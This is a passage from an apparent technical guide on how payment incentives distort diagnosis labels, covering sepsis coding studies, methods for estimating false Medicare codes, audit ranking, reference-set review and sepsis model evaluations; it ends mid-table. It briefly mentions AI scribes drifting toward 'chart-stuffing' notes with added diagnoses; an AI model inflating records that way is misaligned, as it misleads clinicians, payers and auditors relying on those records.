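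Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, used clinical data of this kind to check a large rise in recorded sepsis. They ignored diagnosis codes and counted patients who had a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if they died or left for hospice or another hospital) and signs of organ failure at around the same time. These signs included starting mechanical ventilation or a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear. Staff can't easily add these facts to a chart to raise a bill, because they would have to treat the patient or change a laboratory result.

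The researchers applied both measures to 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. The rate based on billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock rose by 10.3% a year, or about 63% over five years. The rate based on the clinical criteria rose by 0.6% a year, or about 3% over five years, and this trend was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The codes also overstated the improvement in survival. The hospital death rate fell by 7.0% a year among patients with sepsis codes, but by only 3.3% a year among those who met the clinical criteria. Part of that smaller decline occurred because more patients were discharged to hospices. The combined rate of deaths and hospice discharges fell by 1.3% a year, which could have been due to chance. A model trained on the codes might have overestimated how much less deadly sepsis was becoming, because much of the change was in who received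 the code.

In Rhee and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed 510 charts without seeing the billing codes or knowing which patients had met the clinical criteria. About 75% of the patients coded for sepsis had it, compared with 70% of those who met the criteria. But only 32% of all true cases had been coded, while 70% met the criteria. The researchers think the codes rose mainly because staff became better at recognising sepsis, including less severe cases. They did not conclude that hospitals were inventing it. An earlier paper by some of them, *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, cites evidence that greater awareness and higher payment for sicker patients both encouraged more diligent coding.

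In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, but only 1.0% had an explicit code for it. Staff could therefore have quadrupled the number of explicit codes without entering any false ones, even if no more patients had sepsis.

However, better coding of the cases that met Rhee and colleagues' clinical criteria explains only part of the rise. The share of those patients who received a code grew from 24.9% to 30.5%. If the number of cases held steady, that would increase the number of codes by about 22%, far short of the 63% rise. Most of the additional codes must have gone to patients who did not meet the criteria, though this calculation is rough because different hospitals contributed data in different years. Some of these patients probably had milder sepsis. In the chart review,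 the clinical criteria missed 13 true cases, mostly patients with low oxygen who didn't need a ventilator, and none of them died. Others may not have had sepsis at all, and the trends alone can't show how many.

Clinical measures can drift as well. High blood lactate is a common sign of severe sepsis, but doctors were ordering the test more and more often, so Rhee and colleagues decided in advance to leave it out of the main comparison over time. When they included it, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year. Before using a clinical measure to check a code, a developer should plot how often staff order each of its tests.

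Codes can also miss an increase. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis rose by 2.8% a year in clinical data between 2009 and 2018, while two code-based counts fell by 2.9% and 4.0% a year.

### Estimating the share of false codes

Zapzalka and colleagues use a downstream variable to estimate what share of a writer's codes are false. They presented the final version of their method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 as *Disentangling misreporting from genuine adaptation in strategic settings*.

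The method needs suspect data, where writers have a reason to add a code, and clean data, where they don't. If a disease makes people more likely to die, people with true codes die more often than similar people without the disease. People with false codes don't, so each false code brings down the death rate of the coded group. The estimated share of codes that are false is (τ′ − τ) / δ′, where:

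- τ is the difference in death rates, in the suspect data, between people with the code and similar people without it, averaged over the people who have the code.
- τ′ is what that difference would be if every code were true. It takes the disease's effect on deaths from the clean data and averages it over the same coded people.
- δ′ is the disease's effect in the clean data, averaged instead over the people in the suspect data who don't have the code.

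Suppose the disease raises everyone's risk of dying within a year by 20 percentage points. In the clean data, 10% of people without the disease die in that time, compared with 30% of people with it. In the suspect data, people with the code for the disease die only 14 points more often than similar people without the code. The estimated share of false codes is (20 − 14) / 20, or 30%.

Counting deaths gives the same answer. Of 100 people with the code, 70 have the disease, and 21 of those 70 die. Of the 30 without it, three die. The death rate is therefore 24%, which is 14 percentage points above the 10% expected without the disease.

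τ′ and δ′ are equal if the effect is constant, but they differ if the disease is more dangerous for some people than for others. Suppose it adds 30 points to old people's risk and 10 to young people's. Three-quarters of the people with the code are old, so τ′ is 25. Half of those without the code are old, so δ′ is 20. If τ is 19, the share of false codes is (25 − 19) / 20, or 30%. Dividing by τ′ instead would give 24%, which is too low. The method divides by δ′ because it assumes that people with false codes are a random sample of those who don't have the disease.

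In practice, the researchers train one model on each dataset to predict death from the code and the patient's characteristics. They then compare each model's prediction for a person when the code is present with its prediction when the code is absent, and average the differences over the groups in the formula.

The estimate doesn't depend on how common the disease is. If an insurer prevents half of the cases, it will record fewer, but the remaining true cases still carry the same additional risk. Zapzalka and colleagues tested this with simulated loan applications based on the characteristics of 30,000 real credit card customers. Some applicants found jobs and others only claimed to have one. The estimates stayed close to the true share of false claims no matter how many applicants had really found work. A method that compared only how often people reported a job was accurate only when nobody's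 true employment had changed.

A good downstream variable has to depend strongly on the disease. If the disease raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points, a 1-point error in τ changes the answer by 5 percentage points, but if it raises the risk by only 2 points, the same error changes the answer by 50 percentage points. This is one reason transfusions provided so little information about mild anaemia after childbirth.

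### The test on Medicare patients

Zapzalka and colleagues applied the method to 166,539 people who were in traditional Medicare throughout 2018 and joined a private plan in 2019. The clean data came from 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare. They compared deaths in the two groups during 2019, after adjusting for age, race, sex and the conditions recorded in 2018. Private insurers had not yet influenced the 2018 records of the people who later joined them.

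The researchers kept only groups of diagnoses that raised the risk of death by more than 10 points and appeared in at least 1% of the people who switched. Eight paid groups and two unpaid ones met both criteria.

| Diagnosis group | Affects payment | Estimated share false | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis or weakness of one side of the body | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6% to 31.1% |
| Malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4% to 24.1% |
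| Metastatic cancer or acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2% to 24.8% |
| Sepsis and shock | Yes | 14.7% | −0.6% to 19.2% |
| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9% to 19.8% |
| Heart and lung failure and shock | Yes | 4.4% | 1.4% to 14.6% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 2.7% | −3.1% to 13.3% |
| Artificial openings for feeding or elimination | Yes | −1.7% | −10.9% to 16.9% |
| Delirium and encephalopathy (disturbed brain function) | No | −1.1% | −10.1% to 6.4% |
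| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4% to 1.2% |

The true share of false codes can't be negative, so the small negative estimates are best read as zero. Both unpaid groups came out close to zero, as expected if insurers have no reason to add those codes. Four of the eight paid groups were clearly above zero. The researchers compared methods on two paid and two unpaid groups, and comparing only how often the codes appeared gave negative estimates for all four, so that method would have missed the problem.

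These results support the method, but they check it on only two unpaid groups, and the interval for delirium is wide enough that 6% of its codes could be false. The intervals for the paid groups are wide too. For malnutrition, the true figure could be anywhere from one code in 20 to almost one in four.

The researchers also used the cancer group to estimate the share of false codes separately for five insurers. The fifth "insurer" was all the smaller companies combined, so a low figure for it could hide a high share at one of them. Two of the five had shares that were statistically distinguishable from zero. The other three results don't rule out false codes, because each estimate used fewer patients and was less certain.

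### When true cases look false

The method assumes that the disease has the same effect on deaths in both datasets. People who think private insurers are recording real but neglected illness have a strong objection to this assumption. Suppose an insurer's 100 coded patients all have the disease, but 30 have a mild form that raises the risk of death by 5 points instead of 20. The average effect is then 15.5 points, and the formula gives a false-code rate of 22.5%, although none of the codes are false. If the mild form carried no additional risk, the result would be 30%, the same as in the earlier example with 30 false codes.

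There is good evidence that more diagnosis brings in milder cases. Welch, Sharp and colleagues (2011) compared how often doctors in different parts of the United States diagnosed nine serious chronic conditions. The data covered 5,153,877 people in traditional Medicare, according to HealthDay's *Regional Variation in Chronic Disease Case Fatality Rates*. Where doctors diagnosed these conditions more often, a smaller share of the diagnosed patients died. These people were not in private plans, so risk-adjusted payments to insurers don't explain the pattern. The falling death rate among Americans whose records have a sepsis code probably has a similar cause.

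This objection stands despite the near-zero results for unpaid codes. An insurer has as little reason to look for mild cases of an unpaid condition as to invent them, so the results would be near zero under either explanation. Zapzalka and colleagues acknowledge that private insurers may identify conditions that would go unreported in traditional Medicare.

Better treatment can cause the same error. If an insurer keeps people with a disease alive, the disease's effect on deaths falls, and the formula counts the improvement as false codes. Preventing the disease doesn't distort the estimate.

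Other failures push the estimate down. If traditional Medicare leaves out some true cases, the clean data's "healthy" group includes ill people, which makes the disease look less dangerous. A true effect of 20 points might appear as 18, and the worked example would then give (18 − 14) / 18, or 22%, instead of 30%. The estimate is also too low if staff give false codes to people who are already frail in ways the data don't capture, because their higher death rate makes the codes look true. This possibility makes the method's assumption that false codes fall at random doubtful. The German birth weights may have the same problem, because hospitals there probably considered the babies' health when choosing which weights to change.

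No statistical test can confirm that the data include every characteristic that affects both illness and death, so the safest reading of "15% false" is that the codes predict death about 15% less strongly than they would if they meant the same thing as in the clean data. Knowing about this weaker prediction, whatever caused it, is useful to someone building a model that predicts deaths, but it isn't enough to accuse an insurer of fraud.

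### Ranking writers for an audit

*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes ranking insurers by how willing they are to exaggerate diagnoses, so that an auditor who can check only a few knows where to start. In the paper's model, each insurer reports the diagnosis rate that gives it the largest payment minus the cost of exaggerating, such as the risk of a penalty. This cost grows faster and faster as the reported rate moves away from the true one. The weight an insurer gives to the cost is called λ, so an insurer with a lower λ is more willing to exaggerate.

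An auditor can't work out λ from the reported rate alone. Suppose the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then does best by reporting the true rate plus 1/(2λ). A reported rate of 10% could come from a true rate of 5% and a λ of 10, or from a true rate of 9% and a λ of 50. If the true rate is also 10%, the insurer isn't exaggerating, so λ is infinite. Without knowing the true rate, the auditor can find only the lowest possible λ, which is 5 for a reported rate of 10%, by assuming that every diagnosis is false.

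Ranking insurers by this lower bound can put them in the wrong order, as Chang and colleagues show with two insurers.

| | True rate | True λ | Reported rate | Lowest possible λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 5% | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| Insurer 2 | 12% | 30 | About 14% | 3.66 |

Insurer 1 doubles its diagnosis rate, while Insurer 2 raises its by less than 2 points. But Insurer 2 has sicker members and a higher reported rate, so the lower bound wrongly suggests that it inflates its rate more. An auditor who started with the highest rates would make the same mistake.

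The solution is to compare what both insurers would report for the same patients. If 5% of a group were ill, Insurer 1 would report 10% and Insurer 2 about 6.7%, so Insurer 1 exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues estimate this by training a model to predict a diagnosis from the patient's characteristics and the insurer's identity, then changing only the insurer to see how the prediction changes. Repeating this for every pair of insurers ranks them by how much they exaggerate, but it doesn't give the size of each insurer's λ.

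The researchers tested several versions on simulated data with 20 insurers and 500 patients each. In one test, the insurers most willing to exaggerate had noticeably healthier members. An auditor who used the best version to check seven insurers found, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders. Ranking by reported diagnosis rates did worse than choosing at random when the differences in members' health were largest, because it sent auditors to the insurers with the sickest patients.

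The test on real data is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues looked at diagnoses of uncomplicated diabetes among 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, treating each US state as one writer. As the researchers had expected, states ranked as more willing to exaggerate tended to have more for-profit providers. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29 (p = 0.036). But the researchers compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, and about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were related to it.

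The ranking also counts any remaining difference between insurers as exaggeration. An insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would rank as a worse offender than one whose doctors miss it. Chang and colleagues suggest first running the ranking alongside existing audits, without acting on it, to see how often it flags the wrong insurer.

### Why unusual records are a poor guide

Many fraud detectors use *anomaly detection*, in which a program learns what ordinary records look like and flags those that stand out. This works only if false records look unusual. If a frail 85-year-old is falsely coded as malnourished and survives the year, the record looks much like a true one, because many malnourished people survive too.

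Zapzalka and colleagues tried an anomaly detector called a one-class support vector machine. They trained it on people in the clean data who had a condition, then used it to look for unusual cases among people with the same code in the suspect data. It gave similar estimates for paid and unpaid codes and for every insurer, so it couldn't distinguish paid codes from unpaid ones or one insurer from another.

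Detectors that measure how far each record is from its nearest neighbours can miss false records when they are common. If a clinic gives the same false code to most of its older patients, those records are close to one another and look normal. The detector may instead flag an accurate record from the same clinic.

In Chang and colleagues' simulation, a nearest-neighbour detector found 52% of the five worst insurers after seven audits, compared with 86% for their best method. Their method had no advantage when all the insurers had similar patients. The detector then averaged 0.65 and their method 0.61 on a score from 0 to 1 for finding the worst offenders early, a difference well within the variation between runs. Unlike the one-class method, a nearest-neighbour detector needs no clean data, and it may still catch isolated false records that look unlike the rest.

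## Building a reference set from people with nothing at stake

Statistical tests can suggest that recording practices have changed more than patients' health has, but they rarely show how many diagnoses are false or how many true ones are missing. To find out, someone has to judge some of the cases again. A *reference set* is a sample of cases judged by people who gain nothing from the answer, using evidence that the writer of the original record did not control.

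A developer can use a reference set to estimate how often the records are wrong, in both directions, and to score a model against something closer to the truth. A few hundred cases may be enough for both, without re-judging the whole training set.

### Choosing the cases

The first step is to divide the records by writer and period, using the dates in the calendar of incentives, then draw cases at random from each group. The writer might be a hospital, a ward or a single doctor. A random draw from the whole dataset could easily include only two or three records from a small clinic.

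Each group also needs records without the diagnosis, because checking only those with it can miss many cases. For *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023), doctors reviewed 10,334 charts from stays at ten German hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Billing codes recorded severe sepsis in 1.4% of stays, but the reviewers found it in 3.3%. They confirmed 83% of the coded cases, but only 34% of the true cases had a code. Because codes affect what German hospitals earn, an auditor might have looked only for exaggeration. Checking just the coded charts would have shown that most were correct and missed the larger error, which was the number of uncoded cases.

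Because sepsis is rare, a simple random sample would have been mostly patients who clearly didn't have it. The researchers instead sampled equal numbers of short and long stays, with and without intensive care, from each year. This produced 1,310 cases of severe sepsis, or 12.7% of the charts. To recover the true rate of 3.3%, they weighted each chart by the number of stays it represented. Without the weights, their estimate would have been almost four times the true rate.

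### Why suspicious cases can't give a rate

Suppose an auditor checks the 100 records that a fraud detector ranks as most suspicious and finds that 60 are false. The detector is evidently useful, but the result doesn't show whether 1% or 30% of the other records are false. Similarly, patient charts chosen because they contain a certain code can't show how many cases the code missed. Fleischmann-Struzek, Thomas-Rüddel and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies*, criticise earlier sepsis studies for choosing charts this way.

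A team can still review suspicious cases if it keeps them separate from a random sample and uses only the random sample to estimate the error rate. In *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning*, half of each reviewer's cases had the highest scores on a measure of possible error, and the other half were drawn at random.

### Judging each case

Reviewers should not see the original entry, its effect on payment or the model's prediction. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019) suggests how seeing an earlier verdict can affect reviewers. The study compared diagnoses of 249 patients using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The treating doctor's first impression agreed with the verdict of three outside experts at 0.58.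 The hospital investigators' final verdict agreed with the experts' at 0.79, but the experts could read the investigators' verdict before deciding. The investigators also had more test results than the treating doctor, so the experts' access to their verdict may explain only part of the closer agreement.

Reviewers should start with evidence the writer couldn't easily shape, such as laboratory results, scans, the drugs the patient received and what happened later. They can then read the notes and say whether their verdict has changed. If the notes often move reviewers towards the better-paid diagnosis, the developer has reason to suspect that payment influenced what was written.

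Some of the evidence reviewers use may also be among the model's inputs. *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables* acknowledges this problem. Its reference diagnoses came from a panel of three doctors who had seen some of the same vital signs and laboratory results that were being tested as predictors. A model can agree with reviewers partly because both relied on the same temperature reading.

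Recordings of visits are another source of evidence in clinics that use an AI scribe. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed notes, to catch a drift towards "chart-stuffing", but they give no results. One reviewer could listen without seeing the note and list every symptom, finding and diagnosis mentioned. A second reviewer could then mark each statement in the note as heard, not heard or contradicted. A statement that nobody said aloud may still be true, because the doctor may have examined the patient in silence or taken the fact from an old letter. The audio shows whether the note matches the conversation, but reviewers still need test results to decide whether the patient was ill. The clinic also has to keep the recordings, with patients' consent.

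Two people should judge each case independently. Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues had two investigators review every chart with a structured protocol, discuss any disagreements and obtain a third review. The developer should save both answers from before the discussion, because they show how uncertain the diagnosis is. Having two people judge only some of the charts takes less work. Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested pairs of doctors on 40 random charts before the main review began.

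### Working out the true rate

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records and 12% of them are labeled positive for a disease. Reviewers check a sample of both groups, confirming 70% of the positives and finding the disease in 2% of the negatives.

| | Records | Share with the disease | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive records | 1,200 | 70% | 840 |
| Negative records | 8,800 | 2% | 176 |
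| All records | 10,000 | 10.2% | 1,016 |

The true prevalence is therefore 10.2%, not 12%. The difference looks small because 176 missed cases partly cancel out 360 false ones. A team that compared only the totals would think the records were nearly right, and a team that reviewed only the positives would put the prevalence at 8.4%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error for a share p, estimated from n randomly chosen cases, is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 reviewed positives and a share of 70%, the margin is 4.5 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 65.5% and 74.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many charts.

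Negatives need at least as much attention as positives. If 2% of 400 reviewed negatives have the disease, the estimate is based on only eight patients, and the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 4%. That would be about 90 to 340 missed cases among 8,800 negative records. The 4.5-point margin on the positives changes the estimated prevalence by only about half a point, because positives are 12% of the records. A developer who mainly wants to know the prevalence should therefore review more negatives than positives.

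Assuming each chart takes 20 minutes, two reviewers would need a combined 267 hours to review 400 positives. If a quarter of the charts go to a third reviewer, the total is 300 hours. Adding 400 negatives at the same rate brings it to 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. Charts from long hospital stays could take much longer. Grattan and colleagues considered 180 notes the most that their single reviewer could manage.

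A quarter of the items could plausibly need a third review. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, two experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, and an adjudicator settled the 29% on which they disagreed. In about three-quarters of those disagreements, the two answers were equivalent or the difference did not matter clinically. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of them.

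Comparing writers takes more charts than estimating one overall figure. If the 400 positives are split equally across four hospitals and two periods, each combination has 50, and the margin of error grows to about 13 points. Samples of that size are enough to detect a fall in the confirmed share from 90% to 50%, but not from 75% to 65%.

### Reporting two scores

A developer should report how well the model matches the records, how well it matches the reference set, and the gap between the two. The reference score has to use the sampling weights. In the example, each of the 400 reviewed positives represents three records, and each of the 400 reviewed negatives represents 22.

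Suppose a model flags 360 of the 400 reviewed positives, including 252 of the 280 patients who had the disease. It also flags 20 of the reviewed negatives, including two of the eight who had it. Its recall against the records is 360 out of 400, or 90%. Against the weighted reference set, it finds 252 × 3 + 2 × 22 = 800 of the 1,016 true cases, so its recall is 79%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 88%, close to the 90% measured against the records. The model's precision is 71% against the records and 53% against the reference set.

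The same report should give the scores for each group of writers and each period. In this invented example, Hospital A began paying a bonus for recorded diagnoses in July and Hospital B did not.

| Hospital and period | Precision against the records | Precision against the reference set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before July | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| A, after July | 72% | 54% | 18 |
| B, before July | 61% | 58% | 3 |
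| B, after July | 62% | 58% | 4 |

More of the model's false alarms at Hospital A now match false diagnoses, so a team looking only at the first column of scores would wrongly think the model had improved there. Each reference score also needs a margin of error, which would be about 10 points with 100 reviewed alarms in each row. The small gaps could therefore be due to chance, and so could the apparent fall from 57% to 54%.

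Real hospitals can differ widely in how completely they code sepsis. In Schwarzkopf and colleagues' study, the share of true sepsis cases that had a sepsis code ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another. The researchers also calculated each hospital's death rate from sepsis, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The rates from billing data were almost uncorrelated with those from the chart review (r = 0.09). An average gap across all ten hospitals would have hidden these differences.

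### Sepsis models that learn from doctors' suspicion

A model's score can mislead even when the labels are correct, because the inputs, such as an order for antibiotics, can reveal what doctors already think. Wiens suspected this of Epic's sepsis model. Incentives affect such orders too, because Medicare judges American hospitals on how promptly they treat sepsis. To test for this problem, a developer has to discard predictions made after the doctor first acted.

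*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's older sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The researchers measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. With both restrictions, the model caught only 20% of sepsis cases at the hospital's alert threshold.

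In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. A test that counts only predictions made before the criteria are met therefore still credits the model for many cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

Some of the fall happens because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that missing data explains much of the fall in Epic's model and that reliance on doctors' orders explains some of the rest. The exact share due to each is uncertain, partly because the comparison model used nurses' assessments, which may also reflect suspicion.

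Another test of the older model, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic's newer model does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians first acted. So the model seems to find patients before clinicians begin treating them. It still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the older model in August 2025.

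The labels in this test still depended on clinicians' suspicion, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If everyone missed a case, the patient counted as not having sepsis, and a correct alert from the model counted as a false alarm. The new model's alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later made it look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the new model went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

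In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by running the newer model silently, so clinicians never saw its scores. Across 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, removing predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference. But when the researchers kept only predictions from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors often order that test when they suspect sepsis, so the newer model's scores may still partly reflect their suspicion.

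Dutta and colleagues also come close to a two-score report by scoring the same model against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition behind Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 for Sepsis-3, which the model was trained on, and 0.85 for the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally. But a computer applied all three definitions to the hospitals' own records, and the researchers checked only 35 charts by hand. The results show how much the score depends on the definition, but not how well the model would score against independent reviewers' judgments.

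A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether it is scored per patient or per prediction. Most studies take the model's highest score for each patient, although in practice it produces a new one every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the newer model both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from six to 24. They tested the standard version, without the local training that the other two studies used, so the model may do better elsewhere.

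Even an early sepsis warning may come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that warns three hours before that point would count as early, but its warning would come, on average, four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

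### When the reference is also wrong

The original writer still has some influence on reviewers. Schwarzkopf and colleagues withheld the billing data from their reviewers, but some charts contained diagnosis codes. Omissions are harder to handle, because a reviewer can't interpret a test that nobody ordered. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues, 2025) found that the charts in the same German set never mentioned sepsis in half of the severe cases. The reviewers could identify those cases from other evidence, but they may have missed patients who had fewer tests. Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", and the developer should report how often they do.

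Experts also disagree about what they see. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) asked 94 doctors, mostly intensive care specialists, to classify the same five written cases. The doctors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29, and only 0.11 without the one case designed to be obvious. For a patient with suspected pneumonia and heart failure, 34% chose septic shock, the most severe category, and 30% chose "none of the above". Doctors who felt very confident about the definitions agreed with each other no better than the rest.

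The German reviewers agreed much more closely, with scores of about 0.9 on similar measures. They had training and a fixed protocol, but many of their charts were easy ones from patients with no infection. Strategic errors tend to occur in borderline cases, where reviewers agree least. Developers should report agreement on those cases separately, since a high overall figure may come mostly from the easy ones.

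A small reviewer error rate matters most among the negative records. In the worked example, reviewers found the disease in 2% of negative records. If they wrongly diagnose it in 1% of healthy patients, about half of those diagnoses are wrong, and the true prevalence is about 9.3% instead of 10.2%. A third reviewer is worth having for every negative record that the first two call positive.

A reference set also goes out of date. The German charts are from 2015 to 2017, and Thomas-Rüddel and colleagues wrote that mandatory quality checks using the same codes would begin in 2026. These checks would give hospitals a new reason to change how they code sepsis, so the old error rates may no longer apply. A developer would need charts from after the checks begin to estimate the error rates used to correct a model's training labels.

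Finally, the reference can become a target. The national tracking definition in Dutta and colleagues' study uses clinical data, including cultures and antibiotics, instead of billing codes. It is now the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital death rates. If that measure takes effect, a hospital could improve its result by ordering cultures and longer courses of antibiotics for less sick patients. More of these patients would meet the definition, so the death rate would fall even though sepsis care had not improved.

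Developers can create the same problem on a smaller scale by choosing the best of 50 models on one reference set, because the winner may just happen to fit those charts. They can publish the review method and overall error rates while keeping the chart list private, add new cases each year, and save some for a single final test. Keeping the review separate from audits that carry penalties also helps, because a hospital that could lose money over the result has a reason to influence which charts the reviewers see.

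## Correcting labels that are already distorted

A few hundred carefully judged charts can show how wrong a set of labels is, but they are usually too few to train a model on. The developer still has thousands of distorted labels and has to decide what to do with them. In rough order of preference, the options are:

1. Predict a different outcome, which the writers have less reason or less power to distort. Nobody then has to estimate the error.
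2. Train only on data from before the incentive. The label stays the same, and again nobody has to estimate the error.
3. Model the error, using measured error rates. All the data remain usable, but the result is only as good as the rates.
4. Subtract an average. This takes a single number and can correct a total, but it is wrong for most individual writers.
5. Abandon the label. This means giving up the model or delaying it, which is still better than using one that nobody can check.

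### Predicting a different outcome

A *proxy label* is a recorded stand-in for what the developer wants to predict, as when an arrest is used to represent a crime, or a manager's review to represent good work. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate the outcome people care about from the proxy in the data, and call the link between them the measurement model. They draw all three in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which can expose problems that are easy to miss in a spreadsheet. For example, enrolling patients in a treatment programme can both improve their health and raise their medical costs, so cost is a poor stand-in for illness wherever such programmes exist.

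Cost is also the proxy in the best-known case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

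The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. Nobody had falsified the costs, but the remedy is the same as for strategic recording, which is to predict something closer to illness. The replacement also needs its own row in the data inventory. A count of recorded chronic conditions seems closer to illness than cost does, but it would be a bad choice if some of the clinics had AI scribes that add diagnoses.

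*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) offers a test for choosing between proxies. If the true state causes the proxy, as illness causes spending, then people in the same true state should have the same chance of each proxy value, whatever group they belong to. Spending fails this test because it differs between equally ill Black and white patients. The test can also group people by who recorded the proxy. A sepsis code fails if equally ill patients are more likely to receive it at a hospital that pays a bonus for it.

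Other proxies come before the outcome, such as high blood pressure used to stand in for a later stroke. For these, the test is reversed. Among people with the same blood pressure, strokes should be equally common in every group.

A proxy that passes the test can be useful even if it is too rare or too noisy to train on. If it is more common at one hospital than at another among patients with the same model score, the true state must differ too, so the score means different things at the two hospitals. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide one. Mhasawade and colleagues note that some of their conclusions depend on assumptions they haven't fully worked out. No data can prove that a proxy passes, because the test refers to the true state, which is not observed. For example, deaths are a plausible proxy for severe illness, but they fail the test if one hospital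 treats the illness better than another.

### Using data from before the incentive

If no better outcome exists, the developer can keep the label and use only records from before anyone had a reason to distort it. The cut-off should be the earliest date in the calendar of incentives on which any writer knew about the new use.

Medicare does something similar, but it uses records from outside the incentive rather than from before it began. It bases its payment formula for private insurers on data from patients in traditional Medicare, where doctors gain little from recording extra diagnoses. The 2027 formula still uses diagnoses from 2018 and costs from 2019, according to the *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS had proposed updating it with diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024, but decided to give insurers more time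 to adjust to the current version.

The obvious weakness of this approach is that the data are old. The 2027 formula will price diagnoses made in 2026, eight years after the diagnoses it is based on, and treatments and their costs have changed since then. A developer can check how much this matters by testing the model on a small reference set of recent cases.

Records that nobody had a reason to inflate may also be incomplete. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) explains that when doctors in traditional Medicare treat a condition without recording it, the regression behind the payment formula attributes the cost to whatever else is on the patient's record. Suppose many people with kidney disease also have vascular disease that nobody has coded. The price of a kidney disease code then includes part of the cost of treating vascular disease. A private insurer that records both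 conditions is paid for that part twice, even if both diagnoses are correct.

Training on older data also doesn't correct the inputs the model receives later. A model trained on unexaggerated codes will still give high scores to patients at a hospital that now exaggerates its codes. This option therefore works best when the inputs are mostly things the writers can't easily change, such as age and laboratory values.

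### Correcting with a table of error rates

The third option keeps all the records and accounts for their errors during training. It needs two error rates, which can come from a reference set. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, 840 of the 1,016 patients with the disease had a positive record, and so did 360 of the 8,984 without it.

| | Positive record | Negative record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 82.7% | 17.3% |
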